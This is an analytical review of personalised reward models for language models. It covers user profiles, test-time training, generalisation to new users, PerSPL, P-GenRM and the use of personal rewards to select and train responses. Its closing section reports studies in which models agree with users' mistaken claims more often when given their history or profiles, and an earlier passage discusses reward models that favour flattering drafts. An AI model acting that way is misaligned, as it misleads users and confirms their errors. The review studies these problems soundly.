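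Pasting the raw profile into the prompt lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues explain that general reward models were trained only on questions and answers, so old posts are unfamiliar input. The old posts also don't show what the user needs this time, so the model has to infer it.

The researchers trained a separate planner model to write likely criteria from the question and the profile, then gave the reward model those criteria instead of the old posts. This recovered the lost accuracy and often beat the score without a profile, but it remained well short of the result with the true criteria. Given these, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

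The planner's success may not come from the user's history. It learned from about 24,000 training questions what people tend to want, and it might write equally useful criteria from the new question alone. Training a second planner without profiles would show whether the history matters, but Ma and colleagues don't report doing so.

The accuracy a judge reaches when given the true criteria is also a poor target for a model that has only the user's history. The chosen answer was written to satisfy those criteria, so the judge only had to check which answer met them. The criteria came from the user's explanation of the current question, and the earlier posts may contain no hint of them.

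Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a summary of the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by an average of 2.1 points across all 15. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it helped in only five and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. A Bradley–Terry model without the summary scored highest in all three areas, at 69.0% to 71.2%. Two of the five methods received some other user context in both versions, so the comparisons don't fully isolate the summary's effect. Still, if the history were consistently useful, we wouldn't expect its effect to change direction with model size.

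### Updating the reward model on the user's choices

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used label swaps as another kind of control in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The swaps leave the subject matter of the history unchanged, which avoids the problem with using another person's history. The researchers used only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new history would prefer the other response. A model that understood the history would therefore change its prediction every time, but the models with the history in their prompts did so only 14% of the time.

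These models learned something from the history, but it didn't carry over to new questions. On UF-P-2, the smaller of the two was nearly always right on its training data but reached only 53.3% on the test data, probably because it had used the histories to memorise answers. An instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help either. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on UF-P-2 and fell by 1.7 points on UF-P-4.

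Their remedy, storing the history in a weight matrix, is a form of test-time training, which changes some of the model's weights for each user just before it makes a prediction. Added up over all the user's past choices, the change to the matrix is

η v Σ(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Reversing the labels negates every k⁺ − k⁻, so the history's effect on the score gap between two new responses changes sign but keeps its size.

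Suppose the shared weights put response A ahead by 0.3 and the user's history adds 0.8, for a lead of 1.1. With the labels reversed, the history subtracts 0.8, so B leads by 0.5 and the prediction changes. If the shared weights had put A ahead by 1.0, A would still lead by 0.2 after the reversal. Reversing the labels therefore doesn't always change the prediction, but it did in 77.8% of cases.

The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for the smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Each prediction used four past choices.

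| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| History in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Test-time training was also the most accurate method with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. It scores responses without the user's history in the prompt, which made it 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the version that includes the history. Adding the history changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

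These results show that small models can learn to use the direction of a preference when that preference fully determines the user's choice. All the users were simulated, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't report results for real people, whose preferences are weaker and less consistent. UF-P-2 has only two users, both present in training. The comparison with other methods depends heavily on the set-up. VPL scored 50.2% on UF-P-2 here but 74.8% in Poddar and colleagues' own tests, and PLUS scored 51.8% here but 69.4% in the tests by Nam and colleagues.

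### Why the gains are small

Noise in people's choices is one possible explanation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had participants judge the same pairs twice, and their answers suggest that even a perfect model would score only about 80%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 71% for pairs in which participants had first called one response only slightly better. P-GenRM's 72.7% on Chatbot Arena could therefore be near the limit if most of the pairs there are close calls. But the estimate comes from ten people, and nobody has asked the users in PersonalRewardBench to judge the same pairs twice.

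Noise lowers the accuracy of both pooled and personalised models, so it doesn't directly explain why their scores are so similar. It can explain this indirectly, by making the user's history unreliable. If each choice reflects the user's real preference 80% of the time, all three of the past choices that P-GenRM reads will reflect it only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The data may also contain few real differences of taste. In Chatbot Arena, only one person judges each pair, so we can't see whether another user would have disagreed. The last filter for PersonalRewardBench kept pairs on which language models disagreed, but these may be hard to judge rather than matters of taste. A pooled model does well on such pairs if people mostly agree about them.

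The best evidence for this explanation comes from Eldagla and colleagues. Their method could detect an artificial preference, but they found no benefit from personal weights for real people. The results on UF-P-2 also support it, since personalisation can add 25 points on that dataset, where the two users disagree about every pair.

Models may also fail to infer what people want. The label reversals and the pasted profiles suggest this, as does the benchmark *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It has 8,298 pairs of responses for invented users, and human annotators decided which response suited each user better. Models chose more accurately when they received a full description of the user. When they received only passages retrieved from the user's past, they did about as well as with no information about the user.

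In one example, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing. The retrieved passages covered a fat-loss diet but not where the user lived. This was partly a failure of retrieval, since no model could have inferred the user's location from those passages.

Better general reasoning didn't help much on this benchmark. With the full description of the user, o3-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 79.9%, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 80.0%. Tao and colleagues conclude that systems should work out an explicit description of the user instead of relying on retrieved passages. However, their annotators judged on behalf of invented people, and a real person might not choose what a description of them suggests.

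Failure to infer users' stated preferences can't easily explain the small gains on PRISM, because o3 still got a third of participants' choices wrong when it had their own instructions and ratings. Noisy choices and weak differences in taste are more likely to be the main limits there. On Personalized RewardBench, the true criteria almost settle the answer, so the main difficulty is working out those criteria.

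Newer models might infer preferences better, and most of the models in these tests are old. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and the version of o3 from April 2025. SynthesizeMe also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The paper's prompts lowered Gemini's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68.1% to 66.4% and raised it on PRISM from 56.5% to 57.8%, in single runs. The paper suggests that Gemini's training data may have included the public Chatbot Arena choices, which would leave less for a persona to add.

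Personalized RewardBench includes one judge from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February. It scored between 67.3% and 73.6% without seeing the user's profile, so these scores don't show whether it would use a history better than the older models do.

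## Whether personal reward models work for new users

A service that uses a personalised reward model will keep gaining users who weren't in the model's training data. Researchers often report that their models generalise to new people, but they use "generalise" for four different tests.

### Four tests of generalisation

Suppose a company trains a reward model on the choices of a thousand people, including the nurse, and a teacher signs up later. The company could test the model in four ways:

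1. A known user asks a new question. The nurse asks about a disease she hasn't mentioned before. Her other choices helped to train the model, which may already store weights for her.
2. A new user supplies some history. The teacher chooses between a few pairs of responses, and the model reads those choices, or fits weights to them, before it judges the next pair.
3. A new user supplies no history. The teacher has only just signed up, so the model has nothing but the first question.
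4. A new user brings a new kind of task. The model has learned from choices between chat answers, and the teacher wants it to judge drafts of a school newsletter.

A model tested on new conversations from users in its training data can do well by memorising those users' preferences, which won't help it with new users. PLUS beat a pooled model by 3.1 points on PRISM, but Nam and colleagues ran that test on users who were already in the training data. PLUS did best on UF-P-2, where every simulated user has one of two preferences, so even a new user would share a preference with users in the training data.

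A personalised model has little advantage over a pooled one when the user has no history. Meta Reward Modeling would score the teacher's first pair with the starting weights it uses for everyone. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves this case out because its method needs some choices from every user. The first question may reveal something about the teacher, but a pooled model can use it too. Most results for new users therefore come from people who have already supplied some history.

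### Why written reasoning might transfer better than a vector

The case for reasoning chains assumes that people's preferences can be put into words, that language models can infer what those words imply for a response, and that inferring preferences from a history is a skill a model can learn on some people and use on others. If so, a model trained on users who never cared about citations could still read the teacher's choices, write "wants sources", and pick the answer that has them. A model whose only base rewards are brevity and warmth could not learn this preference from any number of the teacher's choices.

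Written descriptions of preferences help more when they cover a single question than when they cover a whole person. Giving o3 PRISM participants' own instructions and ratings, along with an inferred persona, raised its accuracy by less than four points. Seo and Lee found that correct checklists for single questions helped far more, but that tone and pacing were hard to express as criteria.

Good evidence suggests that language models can use written descriptions of a user's preferences, at least when the descriptions are specific. Given the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly always right on Personalized RewardBench, although it had also written the benchmark's answers to meet or avoid those criteria. Smaller models do worse. The 0.5-billion-parameter reward model in the PLUS experiments reached only 69.1% on UF-P-2 when given the simulated user's actual preference as text.

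An ability to infer preferences that carries over between users would help reward models that use vectors as well as those that use reasoning chains. VPL's encoder learns from its training users how to turn any user's choices into a vector, and Meta Reward Modeling learns a starting point that suits new users. Language models aren't reliably good at this inference. In Seo and Lee's preliminary experiment, four of them did little better than chance at identifying which of two checklists explained a user's choice.

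So, by this argument, chains should have an advantage mainly for people whose tastes were missing from training. Researchers could test this by, for example, leaving everyone who cares about citations out of the training data and then measuring how well the model serves them. Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues instead divide users at random, so the new users tend to have the same range of tastes as the known ones, which makes the test easier for vectors.

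### New authors and new kinds of writing

PersRM-R1 judges how well a text matches a sample of someone's writing. Li and colleagues trained it on 63 authors, validated it on three others, and tested it on five who were in neither group, three from the CCAT news articles and two from CMCC. Given one sample from each new author, the 7-billion-parameter version was 93.8% accurate on CCAT and 94.6% on CMCC.

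The test has 334 pairs from only five authors. If the model's accuracy varies between authors with a standard deviation of five points, the average over five authors would have a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2 points, even if each author supplied thousands of pairs. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 94.3% on both collections without any training for the task, so the results can't show which of the two models is more accurate.

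Llama had learned to judge style without Li and colleagues' training pairs, so its score supports the idea that the skill carries over to new people. PersRM-R1's training seems to give a model a tenth of Llama's size about the same ability, which would make it cheaper to run.

Li and colleagues also tested blogs, interview transcripts and chat logs, none of which appeared in training. This test has 439 pairs from three CMCC authors. One of them came from the validation set, so the researchers may already have used that person's other writing to make decisions about the model. PersRM-R1 scored 92.3% and Llama 93.7%.

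PersRM-R1 led RM-R1, the general reasoning model, by 6.4 points on CMCC's emails and essays, but by only 2.6 points on the new kinds of writing. This suggests that some of what PersRM-R1 learned applies only to familiar kinds of writing, though with so few authors, the difference could be due to chance.

The task is always to pick the text that matches the author. A model that recognises a teacher's style in chat logs as well as in essays may still fail to predict which explanation of fractions the teacher would rather read.

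### Known and new users side by side

Cai and colleagues directly compared known and new users, all of them real people. They used 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 annotators from Reddit TLDR, a dataset in which people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained the models on choices from a randomly chosen half of the people in each dataset. After training, the models received some choices from each person in the other half, about three conversations on PRISM and 50 pairs on Reddit, and predicted that person's remaining choices. The researchers repeated this with 20 random divisions.

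The table shows average accuracy per user in per cent. On Reddit, each known user supplied 100 pairs for training.

| | PRISM, known | PRISM, new | Reddit, known | Reddit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, without fine-tuning | 63.9 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
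| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

No method scores more than 0.6 points lower with new users than with familiar ones. A gap this small can mean that a method adapts well to new users, or that it learned very little about the users it was trained on. The second explanation applies to the pooled model, which loses almost nothing because it never distinguished between users. Cai and colleagues favour the same explanation for most of the methods they tested.

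The lead over the pooled model is more informative. For new users, Meta Reward Modeling leads by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. (A version built on a newer general reward model scored 65.2% and 69.6%, but part of that improvement probably comes from the newer model.) Fine-tuned SynthesizeMe, which describes each user in words, leads by 0.3 and 0.2 points, so these results don't suggest that text transfers better than numbers. The comparison is slightly rough because SynthesizeMe was so slow that the researchers scored it on only a quarter of each person's test pairs.

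A good average can hide users whose preferences a model predicts badly. Among new PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling averaged 37.9% accuracy on the tenth it predicted worst, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this must be bad luck, because if the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 20 independent test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would average about 46%. Results for pairs from the same conversation tend to be correlated, which would lower that figure further. But some users may really prefer the opposite of what the model predicts.

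### PerSPL: learning from responses that nobody rated

The main constraint on all these methods is that a new user has made few choices. PerSPL tries to ease this constraint by using a large pool of unrated responses. It outputs only a score, with no written reasoning. The score is a weighted sum of base rewards, as in LoRe. For a new user, PerSPL keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

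To learn from a single unrated response, the model has to decide whether this user would like it, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't suited to that. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one question score 101 and 100, and those to another question score 1 and 0. Both predictions are correct. But the response that the user rejected in the first pair scores 99 points more than the one they chose in the second, so no single threshold separates liked responses from disliked ones. PerSPL adds a penalty for each pair:

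((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

This pulls the average score of every pair towards zero. Once both pairs are centred, each has scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero works for both.

PerSPL then fits a curve for each user that converts a response's score into the probability that the user chose it. In the Reddit experiments, it treats an unrated response as liked if the probability is above 0.8 and as disliked if it is below 0.2, and ignores the rest. It then retrains the model on both the real choices and these guesses, and repeats the cycle.

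The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for new users only. The simulated users in PersonalLLM are random weightings of existing reward models' scores, and those in HelpSteer2 are random weightings of human quality ratings.

| | New users | Choices from each | Pooled model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 simulated | 9 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
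| HelpSteer2 | 50 simulated | 10 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 real | 50 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 real | 12 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 81.0 |

PerSPL has the highest average in every row, but its lead over the pooled model on Reddit depends on which paper's pooled model is used. Xu and colleagues report 64.3% for theirs, while Cai and colleagues report 67.8% with the same number of users and choices. Meta Reward Modeling scores almost the same in both papers, so it beats the pooled model by 5.5 points in Xu and colleagues' results and by 1.8 in Cai and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues' pooled model probably trained badly. Its accuracy varied by several points between runs, and it did no better than the general-purpose reward model whose embeddings it used, which scored 64.6% on the same people.

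On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL leads LoRe by 2.7 points for new users, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3. The interval comes from five runs that divided the same 38 people differently, so it doesn't show how much the lead would change with other people. The 38 people have only 571 test comparisons in total, and half of the people are new users in each run, so a lead of 2.7 points is about eight more correct predictions per run.

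Learning from unrated responses, the main idea of PerSPL, helped little with new users. In four tests on HelpSteer2 and Reddit, it raised accuracy by 0.0 to 0.6 points for new users, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 for known ones. A version trained only on users' real choices still scored 69.7% for new users on Reddit, 1.3 points above LoRe, so most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe there must come from other differences in training.

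### Borrowing from similar users

P-GenRM, which does write reasoning chains, deals with short histories by looking for other people like the new user. Online shops use the same idea when they recommend what similar customers bought. Zhang and colleagues set it up in four steps:

1. They turn each description of a user's preferences that P-GenRM has written into an embedding, and sort the embeddings into 50 groups. The centre of each group is a prototype.
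2. They adjust each prototype so that, combined with a question and the most relevant of a user's past choices, it lies closer to the response the user preferred than to the one they rejected. Two penalties keep it near the centre of its group and stop it from moving far in one update.
3. For a new question, the system finds the prototype nearest to the user, then the most similar users.
4. P-GenRM scores the responses several times from the user's own history and once from each similar user's history.

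The final score adds two averages, where m is the number of chains from the user's own history and n is the number of similar users:

score = (1/m) Σ own scores + (1/n) Σ similar users' scores

Suppose the scores based on the teacher's own history average 6.4 for response A and 6.6 for response B, while those based on similar users' histories average 7.0 for A and 6.2 for B. The totals are 13.4 and 12.8, so A wins even though B scored slightly higher on the teacher's own history. The two averages count equally whether there are four similar users or sixteen.

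The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Chains from own history | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Adding chains from eight similar users to 16 of the user's own raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. But using 32 chains from the user's own history did almost as well, and the differences of 0.3 and 0.4 points are well within the margin of error. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging more chains.

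Comparing rows with the same total number of chains is fairer. With eight chains, using similar users' histories for half of them made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena and added 0.4 points on PRISM. With 16, it added 1.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM. So other people's histories probably help slightly beyond the effect of extra averaging.

Increasing the number of similar users from eight to 16 removed the benefit. Accuracy fell by more than three points on both datasets, to below the accuracy from using the user's own chains alone. Similar users had the same total weight in both cases, so accuracy probably fell because the second eight resemble the user less than the first eight do. A new user with unusual tastes may not have even eight close matches.

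Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes, using eight of the user's own chains and four similar users. They report that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 72.7% with no prototypes to 74.3% with 50, then levelled off. But the 72.7% baseline used only one chain. Eight chains without similar users scored 73.6%, so adding similar users raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The same correction reduces the gain from similar users on PRISM from 2.2 points to 1.8.

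P-GenRM doesn't seem to be less accurate for users with rarer tastes, at least as it infers those tastes. Its groups on PRISM range from 18 to 930 test examples, and accuracy averaged over groups was 65.2%, almost the same as the average over all examples. Group accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, since a group of the median size, 105 examples, has a standard error of 4.7 points. However, P-GenRM's own inferences define the groups, so an unusual user it misclassifies as ordinary is counted in an ordinary group.

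P-GenRM also uses its description of the new user to find similar users, so if it has misinterpreted the teacher's choices, it will use preferences from the wrong people. Every user in these experiments had supplied three past choices. To test whether similar users' preferences make up for a shorter history, the researchers could give the system only one choice from each person, then measure how much accuracy recovers when they add similar users.

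Also, some of these people may not have been new to the model. PersonalRewardBench keeps its test users out of the training set, but Zhang and colleagues say their evaluation sets cover 131 and 720 people, which are the totals for the whole benchmark.

### A new benchmark with six things to rank

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether P-GenRM transfers to new people. They used LaMP-QA, the set of StackExchange questions from which Personalized RewardBench also draws. They had trained P-GenRM only on PersonalRewardBench, and they gave it three items from each new user's history. This comes close to the fourth test, since long questions from a public forum differ from conversations with a chatbot.

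LaMP-QA has no recorded choices between responses, so the researchers made their own standard. Six language models answered every question. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then scored the answers against the user's personal criteria. The researchers added up each answering model's scores, which gave one ranking of the six models in each of three subject areas. Each reward model produced its own ranking of the same six, and the researchers measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation:

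ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1.

| | Arts and entertainment | Personal life | Society and culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, 8B | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
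| SynthesizeMe, 8B | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |

With six models, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/35. Σd² is always even, so the correlation can change only in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057, and every subject-area value in the table fits these steps. P-GenRM is one step ahead of Qwen3 in two areas and one step behind in the other, so its overall lead is equivalent to one step in one area. Swapping two neighbours in a single ranking can produce a difference of that size. Even P-GenRM's best result, 0.714, could be due to chance, since 49 of the 720 possible orderings of six models, or about 7%, would match the standard at least as well.

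P-GenRM's lead over the untrained Llama 3.1 of the same size is larger, at six steps across the three areas. But a reward model can do well here without accounting for individual users' preferences. The rankings combine all the users in a subject area, and the six models range from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5. A judge could get much of the order right just by favouring the models that usually write better answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also among both the six answering models and the three that set the standard, so they may have favoured their own answers.

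P-Check gives somewhat better evidence of transfer to a new task. Seo and Lee trained it on PRISM users and tested it on BESPOKE, where the answers draw on web search. It raised a judge's accuracy on individual pairs by 20 points. However, they compared it with an untrained judge, so some of the gain may reflect what PRISM users want in general.

### How much history a new user needs

If a model learns about a new person, its predictions should improve as that person makes more choices. Cai and colleagues found that all the vector methods they tested this way improved steadily. Meta Reward Modeling was ahead throughout, while LoRe improved noticeably only once it had more examples.

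On simulated HelpSteer2 users, however, extra choices made almost no difference. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of choices per new user from 10 to 50, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.0% and Meta Reward Modeling's stayed at 64.7%. This is probably because each simulated user puts nearly all their weight on one of five qualities, such as correctness or verbosity. Ten choices may be enough to identify that quality, in which case most of the remaining errors would come from misjudging which response has more of it. Real people care about several things at once, so a model should need more choices to learn their preferences.

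Extra writing samples didn't help PersRM-R1 much. With three samples from each author instead of one, its accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points, or about one more correct pair on the standard test and one more on the new kinds of writing. It had less room to improve because it was already over 90% accurate with one sample. Qwen2.5-7B, the model Li and colleagues trained it from, gained up to 3.8 points.

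On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between chat answers, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model with one or two of a user's past choices and overtook it only with three. The teacher would therefore probably get better judgements from the pooled model until they had made three choices. The pooled model's advantage may be smaller for someone new, because its training data included earlier choices by the people in the test.

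## Using a personal reward to choose and train responses

A reward model that predicts a teacher's choices is useful only if it improves the answers the teacher gets. Developers can use its scores to pick the best of N drafts (best-of-N selection) or to train the responding model. Selection requires generating N drafts for every question, while training requires a lot of computation once. After training, any fault in the reward can affect every later answer.

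### Why accurate comparisons can lead to bad choices

A rare error can barely change a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is an average over ordinary pairs, yet often determine which draft scores highest and is selected. Suppose 1 draft in 50 opens by praising the teacher's lesson plan, and the reward model wrongly scores such drafts above all others. Only about 4% of pairs contain exactly one of them. If the model is otherwise right 70% of the time and the praise makes no difference to the teacher, its accuracy on those pairs falls to 50%, which lowers its overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. But among 64 drafts, there is a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) that at least one opens with praise, in which case the system will show the teacher such a draft.

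Random errors also lead to worse choices, because the highest-scoring draft is usually one the model has overestimated. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors also follow a bell curve, wide enough to reduce its pairwise accuracy to 70%. The best-scoring of 64 drafts will have an average score of 4.0, of which only 1.4 is quality and 2.6 is error. Perfect selection would give an average quality of 2.3, so the model achieves 59% of the possible gain.

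Drafts from a single model may also be more alike than answers from two different models in Chatbot Arena. If the drafts vary half as much in quality, the same errors reduce the reward model's accuracy to 61% and its share of the possible gain to 34%.

### Choosing among 64 responses

Ma, Zhang and Zhao measured this share in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 candidates for each task, such as giving an article a headline in its author's style or explaining why a product suits a customer. They compared each candidate with a reference text using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two texts share in the same order. The perfect chooser picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score.

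Even with the user's profile in the prompt, the best of four general reward models got 23% of the possible gain on one dataset and less than 12% on the other eight. On long answers to questions, it did no better than taking a single draft. Adding candidates sometimes made the results worse. When one reward model chose titles for research papers, ROUGE-L fell by 0.038 as the pool grew from one candidate to 64.

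Ma and colleagues also tested personalised methods on explanations of recommendations from Amazon, Yelp and Google. SynthesizeMe's judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a persona in its prompt, chose the best explanation through a knockout tournament. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores of the chosen explanations.

| | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe's judge | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
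| A judge without the persona | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

SynthesizeMe's judge achieved only 1–2% of the possible gain, and a judge without the persona did no worse. A knockout rarely selects the best candidate when the judge is only slightly better than chance. The best of 64 candidates has to win six rounds, so if the judge picks it 60% of the time in each, its chance of winning is 4.7% (0.6⁶), compared with 1.6% in a random draw.

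VPL and GPO chose better responses, but apparently not because they used the individual user's data. When Ma and colleagues gave them another user's data, the scores changed by at most 0.0008. The researchers' explanation is that the writing model had already received the user's profile, so every candidate was personalised before selection. VPL and GPO were also trained on pairs labelled using ROUGE-L, so they could learn what raises word overlap for any user.

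Word overlap is a doubtful measure of what a user wants. The candidate with the best ROUGE-L score also had the best score on BLEU, another measure of overlap, in only 12–37% of cases, so even the perfect chooser is perfect by only one measure. Ma and colleagues describe the references as the users' own writing, but those for the long answers come from Personalized RewardBench and were written by Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human judges to future work. The 1–2% therefore shows that SynthesizeMe's judge is poor at finding the text closest to a reference, but it might be better at finding text the user would enjoy.

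### Training on the score

Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two ways. With GRPO, Llama writes several answers to a question and P-GenRM scores each one based on the user's past choices. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), P-GenRM only picks the better response in each pair, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how well the answers suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.95 before training to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO. Untrained models with 70 and 72 billion parameters averaged 3.16 and 3.21. All three judges rated the trained models higher, so the gain doesn't depend on a single judge.

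The higher ratings may still have little to do with personalisation. Zhang and colleagues don't report training the same Llama on a pooled reward model, which might also have improved its answers and raised the ratings. Language models rather than users rated the answers, and P-GenRM may favour the same kinds of answers as those models because it first learned from o3's reasoning chains.

For Pers-GenPRM, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the best reasoning chains in DeepPref. The model then wrote five answers to each question, and every token earned the score that Pers-GenPRM gave to its step in the reasoning. A good step could therefore become more likely even in a poor answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the results on 300 questions:

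| | Met a deeper need | Risked misleading the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a single score | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with Pers-GenPRM | 76.3% | 32.3% |

Pers-GenPRM beat fine-tuning alone by only about four answers in 300. Nearly a third of its answers still contained something potentially misleading, slightly more than with a single score for the whole answer.

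Li and colleagues also had people rate ten-turn conversations from 1 to 5. Pers-GenPRM's model averaged 3.92, compared with 3.86 for the next best method and 3.18 for reinforcement learning with a single score. Every figure they report for a single turn is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests five ratings per turn. If so, the model's ratings add up to nearly 200 points, only three more than the next best method's, though its lead over reinforcement learning with a single score is much larger.

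In the best-known result for PLUS, Nam and colleagues put the user summaries into GPT-4o's prompt, without using a reward. The resulting responses won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. The abstract doesn't name the judge. If the judge also read the summary, it may mainly have checked whether the response followed it. The result supports using the summaries to guide GPT-4o's responses, but it doesn't test whether PLUS's reward model can choose responses or train a model to write them.

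### Rewarding agreement

A model of one person's approval may reward flattery and confirm that person's mistakes. Suppose a teacher believes that every pupil has a fixed learning style, a popular idea with little evidence behind it. The teacher prefers an answer that builds the lesson around this idea, while nine in ten users prefer one that questions it. A reward model trained on all users' preferences scores the questioning answer higher because most users prefer it. A personalised model that predicts the teacher's preferences perfectly scores the other answer higher, so this problem gets worse as the model's predictions improve.

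The strength of the objection depends on how often people prefer agreement when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users' claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest. Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 overall. In Community Alignment, annotators preferred the less agreeable response to such claims slightly more often, by 2.3 points. SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM both use histories from Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was stronger.

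These are averages over many people, and a personalised model could learn a much stronger leaning from some of them. Experiments that give a model information about the user provide more direct evidence of the danger. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models each student's conversations, or a memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on the poster's part. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

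| | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. The prompt with the memory profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's content. Even synthetic conversations generated by ChatGPT, which contained nothing about the student, made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic by 15 points and Gemini by 9.

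Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a control that helps to separate these explanations. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a questionable claim, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The control, a profile of a different user, made little difference, so the content of the profile matters. All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. With 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding between the profile and the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with neither the profile nor the added text.

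In both experiments, the profile went to the model that wrote the answer. A reward model that reads a persona before scoring an answer could easily have the same weakness, but neither experiment measured this.

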